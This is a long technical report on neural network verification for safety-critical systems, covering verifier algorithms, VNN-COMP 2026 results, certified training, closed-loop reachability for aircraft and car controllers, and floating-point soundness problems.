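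A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the neurons, for example by treating x₁ below and above zero separately. This suits networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. Splitting inputs is impractical for images, because halving the range of every number in even a 32-by-32 colour picture gives 2³⁰⁷² pieces. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

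### Exact encodings

Older methods hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. In mixed-integer programming, an engineer adds a variable d for each unstable neuron, which must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). For h₁, with a standing for x₁ + x₂, the conditions are

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ a, h₁ ≤ 2d, h₁ ≤ a + 2(1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces h₁ to equal a, and d = 0 forces it to be zero. A solver that maximises y under these conditions finds the true maximum, 2.

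Satisfiability solving instead determines whether any input makes y greater than 2.5. The solver tries combinations of neurons being on or off and checks each with linear arithmetic. If a combination leads to a contradiction, the solver can record the reason and skip every later combination that would fail for the same reason. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines this technique with bound propagation. The three approaches have largely merged. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound and adds mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

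### Searching for counterexamples

None of the methods so far is an efficient way to show that a property is false, so many tools start with a quick search for a counterexample. They usually use projected gradient descent, which takes an input from the set, moves it in the direction that reduces the margin fastest, and moves it back into the set whenever it leaves. If the limit in the worked example were 1.5 instead of 2.5, a search starting at (0, ½) would raise x₂ to 1, find an output of 2, and return that input as the counterexample.

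Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that a property holds. SoundnessBench, a benchmark in the 2026 contest, contains counterexamples that its designers placed where gradient searches tend to miss them. Ladner and colleagues report that a simple tool relying on such a search found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

### Why the worst case is so bad

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is easy to check, and anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP.

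The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. In the network, each letter is an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes one ReLU:

1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C))).

This equals 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. The network's output is the sum of these values over all the clauses. The property to verify is that this sum is always less than the number of clauses, so any counterexample is a solution to the puzzle. A few extra neurons exclude inputs such as 0.5. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and on thousands of scheduling and planning problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

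The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks are usually much easier to verify. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off combinations. Katz and colleagues needed only about 37,000 splits per network to prove their first property on 41 of these networks. They often found that fixing about a tenth of the neurons settled all the others. Even networks built from 3-SAT problems are not always hard to verify. The 2026 contest included 100 of them, based on random problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved every one.

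Nobody can promise that a verifier will finish, so a release plan that depends on a proof needs to cover what happens if the verdict is "unknown".

### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

Before 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. General-purpose solvers did little better. Katz and colleagues gave five of them eight simple questions about two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit. Two of the solvers answered none of the questions, two answered two each, and the best answered three.

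Their own verifier, Reluplex, answered all eight in 93 seconds or less. It extends the simplex method, the standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It stores the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into its two cases only after repairing it five times, and many neurons never need that many repairs.

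The harder properties still took a long time. It took just over two days to prove that one network advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. Another proof took nearly 28 hours, and five of the checks never finished.

The 2026 contest ran the same ten properties as 186 separate problems, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, solved all 186, including the five that Reluplex had failed to solve. On the first 45 problems in the published results, all of them proofs, PyRAT took at most 2.8 seconds. Some of this speed comes from graphics processors and some from better algorithms. The tool nnenum proved all 139 of the properties that hold without using a graphics processor. On the same type of machine, SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that uses a counterexample search and bound propagation but no branching, proved only 54.

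Verifiers can now also compare networks. In a set of 50 problems about pairs of ACAS Xu networks with the same layout, α,β-CROWN proved the property in 46 and found counterexamples in the other four.

### The 2026 contest

The contest is the best available evidence of what verifiers can do, because the organisers run every tool themselves on rented computers of equal cost. Anyone may propose a benchmark, which is a set of networks and properties with a time limit for each problem. A tool earns 10 points for correctly proving or refuting a property, earns nothing for answering "unknown" and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing improves its expected score only if it is right more than about 94 per cent of the time. Each benchmark carries equal weight in the final score.

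Participation has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 16 main benchmarks. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 problems. The networks classify images, detect objects, control simulated vehicles, predict wear in aircraft parts, manage power grids, spot malware and filter text. The table gives the number of problems that the four leading tools and SuperSimple solved:

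| Tool | Developer | Proved | Violated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and partners | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | Stony Brook University | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | CEA-List | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen University | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a newcomer that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It finished only 56 problems behind a verifier that a large team has refined for years.

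SuperSimple found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs. So refuting a property is often easy, and the sophisticated methods help mainly with proving one. The gap in proofs is somewhat exaggerated, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the designers of several image benchmarks had removed the problems that plain bound propagation could solve.

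The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of all problems, but almost a third of the problems come from one text-filtering benchmark whose networks have about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases), and it solved all of those. It solved every problem in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. The 209 problems it did not solve mostly involve image classifiers, and 77 of them involve vision transformers.

Contest time limits are short, often about 100 seconds, but a manufacturer preparing a release could run a verifier for days. The extra time would settle some of the open problems but probably not most of the hard ones, because each additional neuron that needs splitting can double the number of subproblems.

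### What makes a network hard to verify

A larger network can be easier to verify than a smaller one. The largest network in the contest is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which cover changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The same tool solved only 123 of 200 problems about the vision transformers, which have at most 76,000 parameters. The comparison is not quite fair, because the designers of the transformer benchmark had left out the easy cases.

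Part of the explanation is that when the input set is small, most neurons in a large ReLU network are stable, meaning they stay on or stay off throughout, so the verifier has little to approximate. The ReluSplitter benchmark shows this effect by rewriting a network to compute exactly the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

The number of inputs also affects how hard a network is to verify. The contest includes networks with 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved every problem about them.

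Transformers are also hard to verify because their attention layers multiply numbers that both depend on the input, then apply a smooth function, softmax, to the result. A ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split, but these operations stay curved however often the verifier splits them. The contest's transformers are simplified, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. One low-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, but that figure deserves caution because the benchmark contains few known counterexamples that could expose a false proof.

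Verification of language models has barely begun. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, but its results concern the attention inside single early layers, not the text the model produces. In the second layer, with changes of up to 0.001, CROWN settled 0.2 per cent of the 480 queries and a method based on zonotopes settled 47.9 per cent. Ladner and colleagues also list a 2026 paper on ZonoGPT by NeuralSAT's developers. Its title describes the work as a step "towards" verifying large GPT models.

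Verifiers now accept many other designs. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) present *NNV3*, a tool that handles video classifiers, three-dimensional medical images and networks that work on graphs, such as models of power grids. They describe their experiments as demonstrations of feasibility, not studies of scale. They also acknowledge that exact analysis can become intractable on large networks, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. For such cases, NNV3 offers a mode that samples inputs and gives a statistical guarantee rather than a proof.

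### Training a network so that it can be verified

A developer who wants proofs can train the network with that in mind. Ordinary training reduces the error on each example. Training for verifiability also calculates bounds for all small changes to the example, usually with intervals because they are cheap, and reduces the worst error that those bounds allow. Researchers call this certified training. One widely used method, MTL-IBP, minimises a mixture:

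(1 − w) × (error under attack) + w × (worst error according to interval bounds).

A larger w makes proofs easier and usually makes the network less accurate.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with this method for the 2026 contest. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are standard collections of small photographs, and ε is in brightness steps out of 255:

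| Images and ε | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

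Ordinary classifiers have for years misclassified fewer than 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. The networks trained to resist changes of eight brightness steps misclassify more than 40 per cent, even when the images are unaltered. A vehicle with such a network would have much better guarantees about its behaviour under small changes, but would make far more recognition errors.

The verifier failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, even though training had made these networks easier to verify. At 1,000 seconds each, the failed attempts alone took about five weeks of computing time.

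The two networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 show how this could distort a release decision. The wide network classifies more images correctly, but the verifier proves robustness for fewer of them. The wide network must classify all its unsettled images correctly, because a misclassified image is its own counterexample and is settled immediately. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent, and that of the standard network between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent. A developer who counted only proofs would choose the standard network, although the wide one may well be better.

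The accuracy loss may not be inevitable. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes theoretical work showing that, for a given network, there is another that behaves almost the same way and for which simple intervals are precise enough. But the known construction probably requires a network of exponential size, so the theorem doesn't give developers a practical way to build one.

### How far this is from a driving system

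The contest has a few benchmarks that resemble parts of a self-driving car, all much smaller than the parts used in real cars. The object detector is a version of YOLOv2, from 2016, with most of its network replaced by a far smaller one. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties. A property holds if at least one bounding box still reports the right object after a small change to the image, so the detector could still place a box badly or report an extra object that isn't there. The detector takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 numbers, while one high-definition colour frame contains 6.2 million, and driving systems generally combine several cameras.

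Results for traffic signs are worse. The benchmark has three networks that recognise German signs, with between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters, most of which are restricted to +1 or −1. The most accurate network classifies 96 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Across 45 robustness problems, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved any property.

Here too, refutation works on larger problems than proof does. The network with the largest input in the contest, from Collins Aerospace, takes in 1.2 million numbers. Four tools solved all six of its problems and found a violation in each. For a full-size camera network, a verifier is therefore more likely to give the manufacturer reasons to reject the network than reasons to release it.

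Manufacturers seldom publish the size of their driving networks, and the contest includes no network that maps several full-size camera streams to driving commands. Faster computers alone are unlikely to close the gap, because the number of subproblems grows exponentially. Reducing the number of inputs that can vary, as in the scene-based specifications described earlier, is more promising. In one benchmark, a network draws the vehicle ahead at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates that distance from the picture, which is at most 64 pixels wide. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The two best tools each settled 20 of the 21 problems, proving the property in eight and finding counterexamples in 12.

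## From the network's output to the vehicle's behaviour

All the properties described so far concern a single pass through a network, but a driving network makes thousands of passes in one journey. The third premise is that results about single passes are evidence about where the vehicle ends up. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, divide the research into methods that check only the network and methods that check the network together with the machine it controls. The requirements in the second group concern the machine's position and speed.

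### The closed loop

At step k the vehicle is in a state xₖ, which might consist of its position, heading and speed. A sensor P turns this state and the surroundings eₖ into an observation, the network C turns the observation into a command, and the laws of motion D turn the command and the current state into the next state. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write the loop as

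xₖ₊₁ = D(xₖ, C(P(xₖ, eₖ))).

Reachability analysis applies this equation to whole sets of states:

1. Take the set of states in which the vehicle may start.
2. Use a verifier to bound the commands that the network can give anywhere in that set.
3. Apply the laws of motion to the set and the range of commands, which gives a new set containing every possible next state.
4. Check whether the new set overlaps the unsafe states. If it does not, go back to the second step with the new set.

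If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe states, the vehicle is safe for that number of steps. Each set may also contain states the vehicle cannot reach, so an overlap does not prove that the vehicle is unsafe.

### Why the error grows

Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, and at each step the network moves it back by half that distance. A car that starts within 1 metre of the centre is within 0.5 metres after one step and within about 3 centimetres after five. Suppose the analysis records only that x lies between −1 and 1 and that the correction lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Because it doesn't record how the correction depends on x, it has to allow for a car at 1 metre being pushed another 0.5 metres outwards. The calculated range grows by half at every step and reaches 7.6 metres either side of the centre after five, although the controller actually moves the car closer to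 the centre each time.

Cai and colleagues call this one-step error. A second kind, multi-step error, arises because many methods divide the possible states into a grid and round each result outwards to whole cells. Their example is a simulated emergency-braking system that uses camera images of a stopped vehicle and updates 20 times a second. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. Working one step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe, even for a car almost 60 metres away and barely moving.

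The size of the cells explains this result. A cell covers 0.6 metres of distance, and a car in the slowest row travels at most 1.5 centimetres per step. But a car at the near edge of its cell crosses into the next one, and the analysis then treats that whole cell as reachable. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the computed set stretches to the obstacle, although the real car has moved at most 1.5 metres.

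The remedy was to join several steps into one large network and compute bounds for all of them at once, which preserves the links between state and command and requires less rounding. Analysing two steps at a time proved 384 cells safe, and analysing three proved 2,669 safe. Simulations had found crashes in 3,463 other cells, which left 3,868 neither proved safe nor found to crash. Joining more than three steps made the analysis too slow to be practical.

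Slowing the controller from 20 updates a second to five also reduced the share of unknown cells, to 3.5 per cent, because the car then moves further between roundings. However, it increased the number of cells with simulated crashes by 4.4 per cent. A developer who compared the designs only by their share of unknown cells would choose the slightly more dangerous one.

Another way to limit the error is to work from both ends. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) calculate forwards from the starting states for most of the journey and backwards from the unsafe states for the last few steps. The vehicle is safe if the forward sets avoid the unsafe states and the last forward set also avoids the backward sets. For a simplified car with four state variables, they ran 47 steps forwards and three backwards. This took 4 to 7 minutes,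 depending on the size of the network, compared with 19 to 49 minutes for forward analysis alone. On an easy benchmark, the extra work made FABRIC about three times slower. The largest system they tested had six state variables, and in all their tests the network received the exact state instead of a camera image.

### Barrier certificates

Engineers can avoid this accumulation of error by finding a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

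- B(x) ≤ 0 for every state in which the vehicle may start.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0 now, then B is still at most 0 after the next step.

A vehicle that starts with B at or below zero can then never reach an unsafe state, however long it runs.

For a car approaching a stopped vehicle, a natural choice is B = v²/(2a) − d, where v is the speed, d is the gap and a is a braking rate the car can always achieve. The first term is the distance the car needs to stop, so B is positive when the gap is too short. In continuous time, the third condition requires the network to brake at a or harder whenever the gap has shrunk to the stopping distance. Verifiers can already handle this single-pass property, and proving it shows that the car stays safe for the whole journey.

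The proof has to cover every combination of speed and gap at which the rule applies, because a single exception invalidates the certificate. This includes combinations that no test drive would produce. Someone also has to find B, which is easy for a car braking in a straight line, but Akinwande and colleagues note that it is often hard in practice.

One solution is to train the certificate alongside the controller and then verify it. In a contest benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the controller of a simulated drone comes with a Lyapunov function, a close relative of a barrier certificate. The function's value falls at every step, which shows that the drone settles at its target. To make the problem easier for verifiers, the designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network that approximates them, so a proof applies to a real drone only if the approximation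 is accurate.

### Collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype

The ten ACAS Xu properties described earlier each concern a single advisory. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, investigated whether following the advisories keeps the aircraft apart. They made assumptions that favoured the system: the sensors are perfect, the ownship obeys every advisory immediately, both aircraft hold a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. They counted a near mid-air collision when the aircraft had no vertical separation and were less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

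Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They first rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. This left a finite number of possible inputs, so they could run the networks on each one instead of reasoning about the networks' layers. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups and traced each group back second by second, keeping only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice needed to reach the later ones. A trace that led back beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet was a complete encounter ending in a collision. They then replayed the encounter without rounding.

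The search usually found a collision that also happened without rounding in less than a minute. In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow ownship from behind. Based on the published starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would pass about 4,300 feet apart if both flew straight. But when they are about 54,500 feet apart, the system advises a weak right turn, and it keeps advising right turns for 54 seconds, until the aircraft are 254 feet apart. Most of these advisories turn the ownship by only 1.5 degrees, and none looks dangerous on its own, but together they cause the collision.

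Another collision involves a flaw mentioned earlier, the jump in angles from −π to π. A few seconds before the collision, the direction of the intruder crosses that jump, and the advice changes from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause.

Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters with both aircraft at the same constant altitude and found about 17 collisions in every 1.5 million. The ownship was flying no faster than 452 feet per second in any of those collisions, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. Another 150 million simulations, in which the aircraft's vertical separation was also changing, produced only about seven collisions.

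They also proved that the system with rounding is safe under narrower conditions. One proof, which took 32 minutes, covers every encounter in which the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Another took about a minute and covers a single pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. Neither proof covers the original networks, which allow a collision at 964 feet per second, but a manufacturer could ship the rounding as part of the product.

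These are the same prototype networks for which Reluplex proved that the system never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is approaching from directly ahead. That proof is correct, but the aircraft can still collide. Single-step properties do not guarantee safe flight unless someone also proves, for example with a barrier certificate, that they are enough to keep the vehicle safe. However, the networks are an early prototype, and Bak and Tran did not test the lookup table that the networks replaced, so the fault may lie in the table.

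### Taxiing by camera

ACAS Xu receives distances and angles. If a network steers by camera, the analysis also needs a model of P, the step from the vehicle's state to an image. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a network to supply one. (This is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz, the first author of *Reluplex*.)

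Katz and colleagues' controller steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 metres per second, using a camera on the right wing. From a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, a network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, and a fixed formula sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The image generator takes p, θ and two numbers that represent other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. They trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, using a second network trained to distinguish generated images from the simulator's. They then joined the generator to the controller to form the four-input network that the contest's taxiing benchmark reuses.

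They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and traced which cells the aircraft could reach next. For generated images, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it, provided its heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and remains there. They could not determine whether the aircraft stays on the runway when it starts near the edge with its nose pointing outwards. In many of these cells it probably leaves the runway, because it has too little time to turn.

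A safety argument that relies on a proof about generated images depends partly on the quality of the generator. All the generator's training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. The generator also produced images with visible faults when the two extra numbers were near the ends of their range, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. This seems reasonable, but an assessor would want to know that they made the change after seeing their first verification results.

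They measured what the generator leaves out by searching for the generated image closest to each training image. The generator seldom reproduces a real image exactly, so strictly speaking the proof does not cover even the training images. The measure is more useful for comparing generators. An alternative version that drew only the gaps between the centreline dashes scored clearly worse. A proof based on that version would have omitted every image with a dash in view, and might have been easier to obtain because it had fewer images to cover.

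### Newer image models

Researchers disagree about the extra numbers. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove them in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, so their model draws exactly one image for each state. They argue that the numbers have no physical meaning, so engineers set their ranges too wide and the verifier has to cover images that no camera would produce. On four simulated tasks, including a braking car, their model gave bounds on the safety margin that were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. They also divided the starting states more carefully, which reduced the unknown share on a pole-balancing task from 21.88 to 8.18 per cent.

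The method has two drawbacks for a release decision. It uses only one image per state, so a proof does not cover changes in lighting. It also trains the image model partly to make the controller issue the same commands as it does for the real images, so the model is not independent of the network under test.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep the variation but tie each extra number to a physical quantity, such as a feature of the lighting. An assessor can then see which conditions a proof covers. They fit the model only to images, not to the controller. On the braking system of Cai and colleagues, they settled every cell, including the 38 per cent that had been unknown. They kept the original image generator, so this gain came from better analysis. With their own image model, they settled more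 than 80 per cent of a colour version that nobody had verified before. The settled cells include those in which they found a crash, so these figures do not measure how safe the controller is. Their guarantee, too, extends to the real system only as far as the image model is faithful.

### Steering networks in fog, at night and in low sun

Ghalan and colleagues bound the steering error at fixed points along a road, then use a short calculation to judge whether the car would leave its lane. This approach avoids modelling the whole loop and suits larger images, but the step from steering to lane position is an estimate rather than a proof.

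Their simulated car drives at a constant 20 miles per hour, and the network controls only the steering. For each road, the highway and the arterial, they trained one network on clear images alone and another on a mixture of clear, fog, night and low-sun images. The four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. Each learned from a larger network that the team did not verify.

#### From lane width to steering tolerance

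The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164, which leaves 0.668 metres, or 2.19 feet, on each side. A steering error Δδ turns a car with speed v and wheelbase L at a rate of vΔδ/L. After t seconds its heading is therefore wrong by vΔδt/L, and it is drifting sideways at v times that angle. Adding up the drift over T seconds gives a sideways distance of

y = v²T²Δδ / 2L.

Ghalan and colleagues set y to 0.668 metres and T to 1.85 seconds, and solved for Δδ. They got 0.0120 of the car's maximum steering angle of 70 degrees, or about 0.84 degrees. A constant error of that size would use up the margin in 1.85 seconds.

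They then took camera positions along the road and, at each one, considered every blend x(s) of the clear and degraded images. They divided the range of s into 16 parts and used CROWN to bound how far the steering could move from its value on the clear image. Finally, they compared the worst possible average deviation over the whole route with the tolerance, allowing s to differ between positions.

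#### Proofs against drives

The team also ran three drives with each network in each condition, always at full strength (s = 1). The table leaves out the clear-weather cases, where the deviation is zero by definition.

| Road | Training images | Condition | Worst distance from lane centre | Stayed in lane | Proved within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear | Fog | 1.32 ft | Yes | Yes |
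| Highway | Clear | Night | Over 2.19 ft | No | No |
| Highway | Clear | Low sun | Over 2.19 ft | No | No |
| Highway | Mixed | Fog | 0.37 ft | Yes | Yes |
| Highway | Mixed | Night | 0.85 ft | Yes | Yes |
| Highway | Mixed | Low sun | 0.54 ft | Yes | Yes |
| Arterial | Clear | Fog | Over 2.19 ft | No | No |
| Arterial | Clear | Night | Over 2.19 ft | No | No |
| Arterial | Clear | Low sun | Over 2.19 ft | No | No |
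| Arterial | Mixed | Fog | 1.95 ft | Yes | No |
| Arterial | Mixed | Night | 1.00 ft | Yes | No |
| Arterial | Mixed | Low sun | 2.19 ft | Yes | Yes |

The proofs and the drives agree in ten of the twelve cases, and no car left its lane when its network had a proof. The highway results are weaker evidence because Ghalan and colleagues chose the 1.85 seconds by looking at when cars began to leave the lane on that road. The arterial road is a fairer test because they did not adjust the value for it, and the proofs and drives agree there in four of six cases.

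In both disagreements, the method rejected a network that had driven cleanly. A drive applies one strength of fog to the whole road, and at every such strength the average error of these networks stays within the tolerance. The specification, however, allows a different strength at each position. Ghalan and colleagues found combinations that push the steering the same way at every position, which raises the average error to 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and 1.210 times at night. These are real violations rather than a result of loose bounds, so no sound verifier could prove the property. But the fog would have to vary along the road in exactly the pattern that is worst for the network. Real fog is patchy, so the specification should allow some variation, though probably not that much.

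The refusal in fog may still point to a real weakness, because the network came within 0.24 feet of leaving its lane. The team trained 16 more networks for the arterial road and tested their driving against a stricter limit. None passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it. At night, by contrast, the refused network stayed closer to the centre of the lane than in clear weather.

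#### The failure between the test cases

In full-strength fog on the arterial road, the clear-trained network's average error is 0.69 of the tolerance, so a check of the captured images alone would have passed it. At a fog strength of 0.41, the error reaches 1.01 times the tolerance. In low sun, the error is 0.37 of the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times the tolerance at a strength of 0.60. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test cases.

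The drives do not support that conclusion. The car left its lane in fog and in low sun at full strength, where the calculated error was well within the tolerance. An error at strength 0.41 cannot explain a failure at strength 1. In both cases the tolerance test missed the failure that happened, and its verdict agreed with the drives only because the error exceeded the tolerance on intermediate images, which nobody had driven through. The same seems to be true of the clear-trained network in low sun on the highway. Driving through thinner fog would show whether the intermediate failures are real, and the team plans further tests of this kind.

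#### Weak points in the calculation

The tolerance depends on the square of the 1.85 seconds, and shortening that time by about a hundredth of a second would bring the 1.01 down to the limit. Ghalan and colleagues report that every highway verdict stays the same across a range of times in which the longest is 1.7 times the shortest. That range includes the roughly 1.5 seconds that drivers need to react to a surprise. The arterial verdicts are more sensitive. At 1.5 seconds the tolerance would be about 50% larger, so the 1.01 would become 0.66, and the two clean drives that the method rejected would fall to about 0.8 and probably be proved.

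Averaging over the whole route is a more serious problem. A leftward error on one bend cancels a rightward error on another, although either could take the car out of its lane. The camera positions are 1.6 seconds apart, and a constant error at the tolerance uses up the margin in 1.85 seconds. Suppose the error were ten times the tolerance at two neighbouring positions and zero at the other 131. By the team's formula, the car would be far outside its lane, yet the average would be only 0.15 of the tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues first tried using the worst single image, but this rejected networks that drove cleanly. An average over a few seconds of driving might avoid both problems.

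The calculation also allocates the whole 2.19-foot margin to the disturbance, but on the arterial road the mixed-trained network already strays 1.30 feet from the centre in clear weather. This may be why it used the entire margin in low sun despite having a proof.

The earlier doubts about blended fog and reliance on a single simulator apply to these results too. The images also come from fixed points along the route. Once a car has drifted, its camera records the road from a different position and angle, and the calculation includes none of those views. Covering them would require an image model like the one in the taxiing study, but the controller in that study receives 128 numbers, while the smallest of these steering networks receives 7,056.

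## Whether a proof holds for the system that is shipped

A verifier analyses a mathematical function, but the manufacturer ships a program that approximates this function on a particular chip, usually after engineers have converted the network to another format and compressed it. The fourth premise is that a result about the function also holds for the program. This premise can fail because the two behave differently, or because a bug in the verifier produced a wrong result.

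### Rounding

Computers round most numbers. In single precision, the usual 32-bit format for networks, a number has 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Between 2²⁴ (16,777,216) and 2²⁵ the format contains only even whole numbers, so a computer that adds 1 to 16,777,216 rounds the answer back to 16,777,216. The order of addition then changes the result:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

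(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Double precision (64 bits) gives 1 in both cases but has the same problem at 2⁵³.

Each neuron adds up many products, in an order that depends on the chip, the software library and the number of images the computer processes together. Graphics processors split long sums into parts that run in parallel, and on some systems the order changes from one run to the next. Because the computer rounds intermediate results, a network with fixed weights may give slightly different outputs for the same input, even though the mathematical function it implements has only one output for each input.

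These differences matter when a property holds by only a tiny margin. In the earlier steering example, the correction never exceeded 2 degrees and the limit was 2.5, so an error in the seventh digit is harmless. If the limit had been exactly 2, the proof would still be correct for the mathematical function, but the program might exceed the limit by outputting 2.0000002.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such near-misses deliberately. According to Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, they were the first to show that rounding makes complete verifiers issue false robustness proofs. They trained image classifiers to be robust and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. Their search had three steps:

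1. Darken an ordinary image until the verifier can only just prove the network robust around it.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted image on which the network comes closest to changing its answer.
3. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel until the running program does change its answer.

The verifier had ruled out the final image. Jia and Rinard ran this search against five implementations of the convolution operation, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors. The implementations' rounding errors usually differed from the first layer onwards, so each needed its own search.

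For a network that nobody has tampered with, the danger seems small. Murray tested three ordinary image classifiers in single precision, using a certifier that bounds how fast the network's scores can change. It gave false proofs only for image changes with a total size below about 0.000002. For changes of the size that researchers normally study, at least 0.141, an attack restricted to ordinary 8-bit images found no false proof. In a 16-bit format, false proofs appeared for much larger changes, from 0.0004 to 0.009.

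### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the mathematical function, and practically sound if they hold for every output the program could give on the computer where it runs. A release decision needs practical soundness, and they argue that no verifier they know of provides it.

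To test this, they hid small components in a classifier of handwritten digits. The components' results, like the sum above, depend on the precision or the order of addition. They have no effect on some computers, but on others they make the classifier give wrong answers, and its accuracy drops from 98.11 to 0.11 per cent. On a graphics processor, one version failed when the software handled one image at a time but worked normally when it handled ten. A developer who tested that network in batches of ten and then ran it on single camera frames would have missed the failure during testing.

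Szász and colleagues ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on these networks, including methods from α,β-CROWN. All ten missed the network that reacts to precision and the hardest of the three that react to the order of addition, though the latter never misbehaved in any of the eight environments they tried. All ten caught the easiest of the three, and four caught the one of intermediate difficulty. The researchers attribute those four successes to luck, because the methods aren't guaranteed to cover every order of addition.

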